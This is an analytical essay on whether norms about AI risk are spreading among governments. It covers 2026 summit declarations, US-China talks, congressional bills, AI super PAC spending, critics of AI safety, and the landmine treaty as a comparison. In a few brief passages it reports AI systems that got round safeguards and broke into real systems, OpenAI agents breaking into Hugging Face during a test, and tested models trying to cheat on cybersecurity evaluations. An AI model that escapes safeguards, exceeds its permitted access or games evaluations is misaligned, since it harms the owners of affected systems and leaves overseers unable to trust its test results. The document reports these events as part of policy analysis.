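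France followed up with its own declaration in November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups as the first signatories. They named loss of control as a risk and promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with independent testing. Five of the six governments had already joined the September appeal, so only France was new. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the US government did not.

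### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Three days after the Security Council session, the United States and China announced an agreement to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese wrote "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) cites analysts who saw no major breakthrough but thought such working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

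Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xi asked both countries to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it always remains under human control (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) has "minimum" rather than "joint". Trump also warned at the meeting that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

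The most specific claim came from the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says the US and China agreed that neither would launch a major military operation without human involvement. The Chinese account includes no such agreement, and Voice of America did not find it in any written statement after the talks. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed to limit the role of AI in decisions about nuclear weapons, so two very different American presidents have reached some understanding of this kind with China.

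That continuity may show a norm forming about the military use of AI, but it doesn't show one forming about AI development. A government can keep a human in charge of every missile and still build a superintelligence as fast as possible. In the same interview, Bessent said that American labs must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

The talks do support a weak form of the acknowledgement norm. Both critical states now agree in writing that AI carries risks that warrant a permanent dialogue and an emergency channel, but neither has repeated the Bletchley language about catastrophic harm in a joint text. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

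### Legislators and data centres

Not everyone in Congress shares the American government's position. The AI Policy Network, which lobbies for AI safety measures, counted 39 members (18 Republicans and 21 Democrats) who had publicly discussed loss of control or human-level AI by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023.

The thirty-nine members are about 7% of Congress, and the standard is low, since a member can qualify by discussing the subject once. The doubling time of five and a half months that advocates sometimes cite can describe only a recent spurt, because at that rate four members in early 2023 would have become more than the whole of Congress by mid-2026. The even split between the parties is more encouraging for campaigners, because it suggests that Cruz's view of AI safety as a left-wing project has not become the settled Republican position.

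A few members of Congress have gone beyond speeches and proposed writing the precaution norm into law. In September 2025 the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to government testing before release.

A year later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence. According to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026), offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Campaigners often link a new norm to an older prohibition, as this comparison does.

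The Sanders–Casar bill is the clearest endorsement of the restraint norm by any national legislators described here. But two legislators can introduce a bill without wider support, and Congress has passed neither this one nor Hawley and Blumenthal's. Both bills are therefore better evidence of norm entrepreneurship in Congress than of adoption by the United States.

Much stronger domestic pressure comes from opposition to data centres, where companies train and run AI. Most Americans had turned against them by spring 2026. People living near a planned data centre typically object to higher electricity bills, heavy water use, noise and the loss of land. In December 2025, Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres, and his reasons included jobs and the power of the very rich.

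Support for a moratorium on data centres does not by itself show that Americans have accepted the restraint norm, even though a moratorium would slow down AI. Most opponents want the data centre built somewhere else or want its owner to pay for its electricity. A company could satisfy them by building a power plant or moving to Norway, and then train the same model, but someone who thinks that nobody should build uncontrollable AI would still object.

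The two groups can still help each other. A senator who already opposes data centres risks less politically by also warning about superintelligence, because many voters will agree about data centres even if they don't share the worry. But this makes legislators' statements harder to interpret, since some legislators may be using talk of catastrophe to advance a cause that is mostly about electricity bills.

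### Was it 2023 or 2026?

Governments do not seem to have passed a tipping point. After one, adoption should speed up, and states that refuse should start to lose standing. Bletchley is the obvious candidate, because both critical states signed, 28 countries acknowledged a possible catastrophe, and governments began to plan further summits and safety institutes. But the number of countries that endorsed such language fell from 28 to 27 in Seoul, and there was no such language to endorse in Paris or New Delhi. The United States mocked the subject with no visible loss of standing, and its G7 partners moved closer to its position.

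The September 2026 appeal looks weaker on paper, because only 20 countries signed it and neither critical state did. Ten of the 20 had also signed at Bletchley. The other ten, including Norway, Finland, Denmark and South Africa, had not been there. Even counting every state that signed either text, only 38 governments have formally recognized serious risks from frontier models in these two texts. That is about 20% of the UN's members, well short of a third.

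Even so, the 20 signatures of 2026 are probably better evidence of conviction than the 28 of 2023. The United States supported the Bletchley declaration, so governments that signed it were agreeing with both their host and the most powerful country in the world. By 2026 governments knew that the United States opposed international rules on AI and had threatened tariffs over other countries' digital regulations. Canada, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands signed anyway, whereas US allies like these had mostly kept quiet in 2025.

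The leaders may still have been reacting to events more than to one another, like Weber's pedestrians who all open their umbrellas when it rains. Their text cites AI systems that got round safeguards and broke into real systems, as well as warnings from scientists and executives. If they were reacting to events, support may fade as memories of the July incident do. In a norm cascade, governments would join because they were embarrassed to be missing from the list. Nothing in the British or French position suggests embarrassment, since both governments pursued the same aim through their own initiatives.

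Adoption without domestic pressure was the best evidence that women's suffrage had passed a tipping point, but it is weaker evidence here. Kenya, Rwanda and the Philippines signed the Bletchley Declaration without any large movement at home demanding it. Under the theory, this should happen only after the tipping point, yet they were among the first to sign. This is probably because signing required little of countries with no frontier developers to regulate, whereas a country that gave women the vote in 1900 changed its own elections. Better evidence would be governments restricting leading developers in their own countries without pressure from campaigners or frightened voters. Neither the United States nor China has done this at these summits.

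Other countries depend on the critical states even for precaution. In September 2026, according to City AM, Britain's AI Security Institute did not get access to Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before its release, although approved American organizations received a less restricted version. British officials pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's latest model. But a government can evaluate a foreign model before release only if the developer, and perhaps the developer's government, allows it.

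Neither 2023 nor 2026 marks a tipping point for precaution or restraint. Acknowledgement of the risk advanced in 2023 and then partly reversed, and 2026 may be the start of a more durable advance. The number of governments that join the September appeal over the next year, and whether any joins without a new accident, would be better evidence than another summit declaration.

### Rivalry and security

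Political scientists have offered explanations for this slow progress other than how well campaigners made their case. Kalish (2025), in *Existential Risk*, compares the United States and China from 2015 to 2024 and asks why AI safety experts had so little lasting influence in either. He argues that they had many attributes of an epistemic community, but that great-power competition pushed them aside. In the United States, early interest under Biden gave way to political division and deregulation. China supported principles of AI ethics and gave experts a role in its institutions, but put ideological conformity and national security first.

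The summit texts fit Kalish's argument fairly well, because the United States and China have signed together only when the text left them free to keep racing. But rivalry alone can't explain the changes over time. The United States was already restricting China's access to advanced chips when both countries signed at Bletchley, and it was tightening those restrictions again when they agreed on guardrails in 2026. France doesn't fit the argument either, because it retreated to protect a start-up rather than to beat China. Commercial ambition seems to have much the same effect as rivalry on countries that are not great powers.

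Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells study language instead in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). "Securitization" means persuading people that something is a security threat, so that unusual measures seem justified. They analysed 25 American documents and statements from government, technical experts and the press, and sorted passages under thirty headings.

They found that people in the government talk about danger in two ways. One identifies an enemy and calls for urgent measures, while the other describes risks that no single actor causes and calls for regulation. A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress, mentions China 696 times. Military themes made up 10.7% of its coded passages and regulation 3.3%. In Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, military themes made up 1.6% and regulation 20.3%.

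Most of the technical experts spoke differently from both, because they wanted to protect humanity rather than one country. This creates a problem for norm entrepreneurs, because a warning that AI will be immensely powerful may convince a government that humanity is in danger, but may equally convince it that it must build such AI before its enemies do. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended developing human-level AI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb.

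Twenty-five texts from one country are a small sample, and some of the classifications are debatable. For example, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells treat the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement as a call for exceptional measures, although it says only that mitigating the risk should be a priority. They also consider whether Trump's governments used the language of threat and Biden's the language of risk, but admit that they have too few documents to tell.

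Their more useful idea is that pursuing national security can also protect humanity. Governments that fear terrorists will use AI to make a biological weapon have a selfish reason to impose safeguards that protect everyone. But the same concern for security makes two rivals less careful if each mainly fears that the other will build a superior AI first, so whether they can cooperate depends on which danger they have in mind.

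This explains the American and Chinese record better than rivalry alone. An AI system that escapes or starts a war by mistake threatens both countries, and they have agreed to warn each other about incidents and, if Bessent is right, to keep humans in charge of major military operations. But they have not agreed to anything that would limit how fast either builds more capable systems. The US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on chips for China three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

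## Who has resisted these norms, and with what effect?

Governments, scholars, activists, investors and companies have all opposed norms about AI risk, for reasons that often conflict. In *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, Bloomfield (2015) argues that researchers' heavy focus on norm entrepreneurs had biased their choice of cases. He proposes the term "norm antipreneur" for an actor who defends the existing order against a new norm.

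Bloomfield argues that antipreneurs have tactical and strategic advantages that researchers underrate when the existing order is entrenched. Some are easy to see in AI. Companies may build whatever the law doesn't forbid, so people who like this arrangement only have to prevent a decision to change it, while campaigners have to win one in every country with a frontier developer. Delay also favours the antipreneurs, because the companies keep earning money in the meantime and can spend some of it on politics.

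But many critics of AI safety campaigners don't want to keep the existing order. Bloomfield's spectrum of roles also includes the "competitor entrepreneur", which fits someone who wants strict rules on biased hiring software and thinks superintelligence is a fantasy.

### AI as a normal technology

The bluntest objection is that the danger is not real. Yann LeCun comes close to this view, putting the probability of catastrophe at effectively zero. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more careful case in "AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually.

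They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it and from getting people to adopt those products, and they argue that a breakthrough speeds up only the invention. Factories got little benefit from electricity for nearly forty years, until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

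Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that institutions will have decades to adapt and that people can remain in control. They consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse, so governments should focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

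This is a good argument against sudden mass unemployment but a weaker one against catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risks come mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which did not require hospitals or law firms to adopt them. Adoption is also fastest inside the AI companies, where a dangerous feedback loop would begin. Nobody can take control of AI for granted either. Forlini (2026) reports in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that the British government found every model its AI Security Institute had tested tried to cheat on cybersecurity evaluations. Finally, the essay describes what Narayanan and Kapoor consider the median outcome and gives no probabilities, so it does not show that catastrophe is too unlikely to guard against.

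Their position in November 2026 is closer to that of the people they criticize. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They plan regular tests to give early warning of this, and in the first ones expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier AI agents had written. They still think organizations will set the pace of change, and they call resilience the most neglected defence. They treat alignment as one defence among several, so they now follow the acknowledgement norm and do not object to precaution in principle, but they disagree with campaigners who rely mainly on slowing AI down.

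Other sceptics find even this too generous to AI. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, attacks the word "normal". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, denies that the term "artificial intelligence" refers to a coherent set of technologies. That is hard to reconcile with the view that AI will transform society as electricity did, so the sceptics are at least as divided as the people who warn of catastrophe.

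### Present harms

Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), is the best-known proponent of the objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Oldenburg and Papyshev compare DAIR's research philosophy with texts by MIRI and Marc Andreessen. DAIR wants technology to serve marginalized communities, and considers it legitimate to refuse a harmful system even when engineers could build it. This is also a norm of restraint, but it is based on concern about injustice rather than loss of control.

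The objection is strongest when it concerns legislators' time, because someone wrongly denied a job by faulty software is a definite victim, while the victims of superintelligence are hypothetical. Sinha (2026) complains in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that safety concerns "completely hijacked" public and policy discussion in September 2026, as has happened about once a year since 2023.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are evidence against this claim as it applies to the public, because reading about existential risk did not consistently make participants less concerned about immediate harms. But the participants were not legislators. On officials, Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, notes that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023,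 European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the wording of that year's extinction statement. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up, and within months, according to Kayser-Bril, she was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

That sequence is suggestive, but it doesn't show that fear of extinction weakened the law. Commercial interest explains the retreat at least as well, since France, Germany and Italy were pressing for self-regulation at about the same time, and France had Mistral to protect.

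Critics who stay out of the argument because they regard the whole subject as a distraction will also have little influence on the rules that come out of it. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who wrote that the left had "completely abdicated" its role in discussing humanity's long-term future, though as an OpenAI employee he has an interest in how that discussion goes.

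### Who benefits from the alarm?

Kayser-Bril, who works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, also argues that the concern serves the large AI companies. On this account, AI executives' warnings that their products could one day destroy civilization make discrimination and deepfakes look minor, and imply that only the companies can handle what they have made. By contrast, American cigarette executives decided in December 1953 to answer evidence about smoking by asking for more research, and other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril notes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of disaster.

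Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked than that they agreed on it in secret. The theory also allows that an executive could be sincerely afraid and still find the fear convenient.

The evidence for the theory is rather thin. Kayser-Bril's main example of duplicity is the March 2023 call for a moratorium, which Elon Musk signed and no company followed. But Musk did not run a leading AI developer at the time, and those who did had not signed the call. Kayser-Bril also attributes the extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, although the Center for AI Safety wrote it and academics signed it too.

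The companies' political spending is even harder to reconcile with the theory. If the industry were warning of catastrophe to avoid regulation, OpenAI's president would have little reason to finance a campaign against legislators who act on those warnings. The theory fits Anthropic better, since the company warns of catastrophe and pays for advocacy of stricter rules. A large company can afford to follow such rules more easily than a start-up can. Any rule Anthropic supports therefore deserves close scrutiny, though it may still be a good rule even if it benefits the company.

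### Innovation and the race with China

Andreessen objects to the cost of safety rules. In the 2023 manifesto that Oldenburg and Papyshev analyse, he writes that technology can solve any material problem, including those technology has caused. He treats stagnation and excessive regulation as the enemies, and tends to dismiss critics as "Luddites" or "communists".

Besides name-calling, opponents of a pause make a serious argument. If AI speeds up medical research, a year's delay means that some patients die who would have lived. Nobody campaigns for these patients because nobody can identify them. Rivalry with China strengthens the case against a pause. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled the best American ones and was free to download. If American companies had paused that month, users could have switched to it.

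These drawbacks are a much stronger argument against restraint than against precaution. A few weeks of testing delays a medicine by a few weeks at most, which is worth accepting if the test has a reasonable chance of catching something catastrophic. The argument about China also applies mainly to a country that slows down alone, which is why "Pacing the Frontier" asks for international tools.

### Changing the subject

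After the July 2026 incidents, opponents found it harder to deny the danger outright because they had to explain away real events. It is often easier to promote a rival norm that people already respect, such as openness or national leadership, or to change what the campaigners' own words mean. Campaigners use "superintelligence" for something that nobody should build until it is safe. Donald Trump adopted the word as a name for frontier AI in general and presented it as a prize, telling the UN in September that whoever wins it "wins".

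The open-weights letter of July 2026 combines these tactics. A model has open weights if anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. After Kimi K3 appeared, the Trump administration considered banning Chinese open-weights models. On 24 July Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, published an open letter, signed by Meta, Microsoft and others, against limits on open models. According to Forlini, Microsoft then posted the letter with a longer list of signatories that included OpenAI.

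The letter's title, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", appeals to two established norms. Huang also wrote that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity", which changes the meaning of safety. Under the precaution norm, a developer makes a model safe by testing it and holding it back if it fails. On Huang's account, society becomes safer when more people have the model, because defenders can use it too.

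Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a ban, calling it protectionist and ineffective, but he asked for stronger safety tests on all models, open or closed. He disputed the claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, writing, "It seems at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true." The answer depends on whether defenders can repair systems faster than attackers can find ways in, which neither he nor Huang can settle by appeal to principle.

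Forlini doubts that the signatories acted mainly on principle. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models. Replit, a software company that signed, wanted cheaper models to put pressure on prices. OpenAI had needed to work closely with officials before its previous release, so it may have worried about the government deciding which models companies can sell.

OpenAI endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" in the same week. The two letters are compatible in principle, since a company can oppose a ban on open models and still want a way to slow the most advanced research, but they are difficult to combine in practice. Governments can only slow that research if they know who is doing it and can make them stop, which is harder when anyone can download a nearly equal model and build on it. OpenAI gave up nothing by signing both letters, because neither required it to choose between them.

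### Money in the 2026 elections

American opponents and supporters of AI regulation both tried to influence the 2026 congressional elections through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns. These super PACs, which included two main networks, spent a total of $79 million across 68 seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

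| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national standard | Stronger safeguards |
| Donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, $25 million | Include Anthropic's Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| New York primary | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic also gave millions to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that the money not be used for elections.

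Bores, a New York state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, writes that the industry aims to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them, and Bores was an obvious target. The super PAC Leading the Future spent money to defeat him, and he lost the Democratic primary in June. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also supported AI regulation and had campaigned on AI safety. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (The Intercept, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026).

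The defeat could still deter other legislators. A legislator considering a similar bill now knows that it may attract $8 million in hostile advertising, though the other side may spend nearly twice as much in reply.

The networks became more cautious after that. By 26 October Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and had $34 million left. Sledge calculated that 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, told him that the companies had underestimated how much the public despised data centres and AI systems "that no one asked for".

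The AI industry spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general-election race, and its candidate lost. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

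Public First's own results don't support such a confident verdict. It spent over $857,000 on a Republican in Florida, who lost to a Democrat backed by Leading the Future. In the closest races, most of the Republicans backed by either network lost, in what *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) calls a sweeping win for Democrats. With a national swing that large, nobody can say how much AI money changed the results.

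The advertisements make the election results even less informative. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online campaigns. One advertisement praised a Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", while another praised a Republican as a "MAGA warrior". People who voted for either man on that basis were not expressing a view on AI regulation.

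These groups may also overstate their success. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, examined Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that served as a model for the AI networks. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%, but it won only 10 of 18 competitive races, along with all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite. Sam Altman of OpenAI had already concluded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

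### Does opposition mean failure?

Under Finnemore and Sikkink's landmine test, having to argue against a norm is evidence that it exists, so well-funded opposition doesn't show that the norms about AI risk have failed. It is also only weak evidence that they have succeeded, because the same donors would presumably have fought a policy that isn't a norm, such as a tax on data centres.

Opponents' arguments are more revealing than their spending. Leading the Future asks for a single national standard rather than none, and the open-weights letter presents openness as a route to safety. Both concede that somebody should make AI safe, which is some evidence for the precaution norm, although they leave plenty of room for a version that requires almost nothing. Opponents of the restraint norm concede much less. Andreessen and the American government reject it openly and without apparent embarrassment.

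Bloomfield accepts that arguments over an existing norm can strengthen it, because the people involved learn from them, but he distinguishes this from resistance that keeps a new norm from maturing. Restraint is a new enough norm that resistance could do this to it. If opponents delay it until companies have built the systems it was supposed to prevent, it will have nothing left to govern.

Opponents sometimes follow a norm they refuse to endorse. Bloomfield notes that the United States, China, Russia and India rejected the landmine treaty but later largely conformed to it, especially by not selling mines. The Trump administration may be doing something similar with precaution. It has refused any new global governance of AI, yet in June 2026, according to Forlini, it effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market over security concerns. By late July it was finishing a voluntary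 framework under which companies would submit advanced models for government review before release. The administration rejects the norm in its speeches but follows part of it in practice, which is nearly the reverse of rhetorical adoption, though it does so to protect national security rather than humanity.

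## What does the landmine campaign show?

The American government has previously rejected a norm while following much of it. It did so with the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, which go off when a person steps on them. Campaigners formed a coalition in 1992, and 122 states signed the treaty only five years later. Whether an AI treaty could follow the same path depends on whether the reasons for that success also hold for AI.

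### From Geneva to Ottawa

Armies long regarded landmines as ordinary weapons. According to Rosert and Sauer's *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020), campaigners had to overcome the fact that mines were legal, soldiers valued them as protection, and nobody seriously disputed that they worked. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons, had placed only weak limits on mines since 1980.

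Three small organizations with field experience, including Asia Watch and Physicians for Human Rights, started the movement with public appeals and reports. Human Rights Watch helped launch the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in 1992, and more than a thousand organizations eventually joined it. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which normally relies on discreet diplomacy, took part in a public advocacy campaign for the first time.

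Rosert and Sauer describe the campaign's methods using a 1998 study by Richard Price, the scholar of the chemical weapons taboo. Data from field hospitals revealed far more injuries than anyone had known about, and photographs showed people who had lost limbs. Against the military case for mines, other studies found that they had little offensive value and hardly affected the outcome of wars. Campaigners also compared mines to weapons of mass destruction, which likewise kill indiscriminately and tend to escape their users' control. Price calls this "grafting" a new norm onto an old one. If mines belonged in the same category as chemical weapons, it made no sense to regulate their use instead of banning them completely.

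The campaign simplified some facts. The injuries were real, but campaigners chose which victims to show. Rosert and Sauer note that the campaign presented civilians as the most likely victims "despite data to the contrary".

At France's request, the CCW's members held a review conference in 1995 and 1996. Every state there had a veto, and those that used mines most would not accept a ban, so the conference produced only modest limits. On 22 April 1996, once this was clear, Canada said it would host a meeting about what to do instead. Fifty states and 24 observers came to Ottawa in October. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed the meeting by inviting governments to come back in fourteen months and sign a finished treaty.

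In the Ottawa process, by contrast, a two-thirds majority could take decisions, and only states that already supported a ban had full voting rights. China, India and Russia stayed away. The United States took part and tried to weaken the text, but it no longer had a veto. Canada could therefore go ahead without persuading the opponents of a ban. The treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999, faster than any earlier multilateral arms treaty.

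### When did the norm tip?

Petrova, in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, counts the ban's supporters at intervals, at first from lists the ICBL kept. The percentages below assume a total of 193 states, which is implied by her calculation that 29 states were 15%.

| Date | States | Share | What the count measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1994 | 4 | 2% | Statements or policies in favour of a full ban |
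| October 1995 | 21 | 11% | Statements or policies in favour of a full ban |
| April 1996 | 34 | 18% | Statements or policies in favour of a full ban |
| October 1996 | 50 | 26% | Attendance at the Ottawa meeting |
| June 1997 | 97 | 50% | Endorsement of a declaration in Brussels |
| December 1997 | 122 | 63% | Signature of the treaty |

Petrova places the tipping point in April 1996, when Canada announced its plan and 29 states had called for an immediate ban. Finnemore and Sikkink place it in May 1997, when 60 states, about a third of the world's total, supported a ban.

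The pace of adoption supports the earlier date. Until October 1995 the ban gained just over one supporter a month. It gained eight in April 1996 alone, then nearly three a month until October and about six a month until the following June. But some of this acceleration may come from the change in what Petrova counts. The invitation to Ottawa committed states to work for the earliest possible ban, a weaker promise than adopting a ban at home.

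If the two sources' counts are comparable, the number of states supporting the ban rose from 60 in May 1997 to 97 in June. That would mean 37 states joined in about a month, more than in the whole campaign up to April 1996. It is more likely that the two counts measure different things.

Finnemore and Sikkink also write that 124 states "ratified" the treaty in December 1997, but they must mean "signed". Even then the number is slightly high, since 122 states signed at the ceremony, although the count may include a few that signed soon afterwards. A signature expresses a government's intention to join, while ratification, which often requires a vote in parliament, binds the state. Canada did both on the same day, but few others did, and the treaty did not take effect for another fifteen months. Judged by ratifications alone, the norm had barely begun to spread in the month when it supposedly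 cascaded.

Petrova's 15% may not be a general threshold either. She finds a similar figure for cluster munitions, weapons that scatter small bombs over a wide area. Eight states had shown support for an international agreement on them by September 2006, and about 30 had by November, just before Norway announced a process like Canada's. Two years later, 94 states signed a treaty. But in both cases, the supposed tipping point is when a government decided to start separate negotiations. So 15% may be the share of states whose support a government wants before it takes that risk, rather than the share at which other states begin to imitate their peers.

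The one-third hypothesis has a similar problem. France and Britain, which both produced mines, decided in mid-1997 to support the treaty, and Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that this may have contributed to the late rush of support. The effect of reaching a third of states is therefore hard to separate from the effect of winning over two important ones.

### Praise and the absence of great powers

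Petrova's explanation of the cascade is more useful than her date for it. She argues that campaigners and a few leading governments engineered the early cascade on landmines by praising states that moved first, and that the states responded because they wanted to be leaders. She rejects imitation and shaming as explanations, and she thinks the great powers' opposition helped the cascade.

The history makes it plausible that pride motivates the first states to join, and that shame works better later, once most states have joined. The deadlock in Geneva gave Canada a chance to lead that it would not have had if Washington had championed a complete ban. Belgium could be the first country to ban mines at home. When only about twenty governments were in favour, a state could be proud of being on the ICBL's list but had little reason to be embarrassed if it was not.

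It is hard to show that praise mattered more than shame, however. At the review conference, the ICBL published lists that both praised supporters and shamed objectors, and Rosert and Sauer describe a campaign that deliberately tried to make governments feel guilty. A government that changed its position after seeing such a list could have been seeking praise, avoiding shame, or both.

Bower (2015), in *Norms Without the Great Powers*, argues that a treaty can change states' behaviour without the great powers, because treaties belong to a wider social system that puts pressure on states whether or not they have joined. He chose the mine ban as a hard case for this theory and found widespread changes in behaviour among members and among outsiders such as the United States.

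The evidence about treaty members is very good. According to Global Rift, 94 countries had destroyed their stockpiles by 2026, a total of more than 55 million mines. The number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

The evidence that the norm restrains states outside the treaty is weaker, because a powerful army not defending its own territory has little need for mines and may avoid them for that reason alone. Russia has used mines on a large scale since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, so any restraint the norm had placed on it did not last once mines were useful.

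### Norm decay under threat

The treaty has also lost members. In 2025 it bound 166 states and 31 were outside it, according to Landmine Monitor (2025). Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, according to the demining charity MAG. Finland left on 10 January 2026, according to a United Nations notice (2025), and Poland on 20 February 2026, according to a second notice. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lebanon has joined in the meantime, so the treaty now has 162 members.

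Ukraine has the most pressing reason to leave the treaty but cannot lawfully do so while it is at war. Withdrawal takes six months, and a state that is in an armed conflict when that period ends remains bound until the conflict is over. The other five could leave because they were at peace. Ukraine has instead told the UN that it is suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not allow, and the ICBL's researchers found that Ukraine had used mines, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

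Norm decay, which García Iommi calls regression, occurs when a norm loses influence over people who used to follow it. A speaker at a press conference held by UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, called the five withdrawals from the treaty legal but also "a retreat from the norms" it had established.

This does not mean the norm has disappeared. Poland told the UN that its "values remain unchanged" and promised to minimize harm to civilians and keep supporting mine clearance abroad. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, a government that explains itself this way still recognizes a norm. But the treaty forbids mines under any circumstances, while Poland's version allows them for a country with a dangerous neighbour. This is a large exception, because most countries that want mines can point to such a neighbour.

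Departing states are also planning to acquire or make mines. *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* (Overton, 2026) criticizes the plan as a threat to decades of humanitarian progress. LRT's *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (2025) cites reports that Lithuania and Finland intended to start making their own mines in 2026, partly to supply Ukraine.

The five states gave notice within eight weeks of one another in the summer of 2025. They all faced the same threat, and no state outside the region has followed them, so their withdrawals are weak evidence of a cascade in reverse. Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in the treaty. Oslo hosted the conference that adopted the treaty's text in September 1997, whereas Finland joined and Poland ratified only in 2012. Governments that helped to create a norm may be more attached to it than governments that joined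 after it had become respectable. This is only a guess from three countries, and Norway also gives up less by staying because its border with Russia is short and remote.

Casualty figures are a poor measure of how much the norm against landmines has weakened. Mines and leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. But half of them were in Myanmar, which has never joined the treaty, or in Syria, where civilians were returning to contaminated land after the civil war.

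The withdrawals suggest that observers can easily overestimate how far a norm has been internalized. European governments followed the mine ban for years without much debate, but they had little reason to break it until 2022. When governments have little reason to break a norm, it is hard to tell from outside whether they would keep it against their interests.

### The campaign against autonomous weapons

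The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is the best test of whether the landmine model transfers to AI. It opposes weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Concern about these weapons is different from concern about losing control of a superintelligence, but some of the same people promote both. The Future of Life Institute led the effort to make "Slaughterbots", a widely watched video about such weapons, and Stuart Russell advised on the video.

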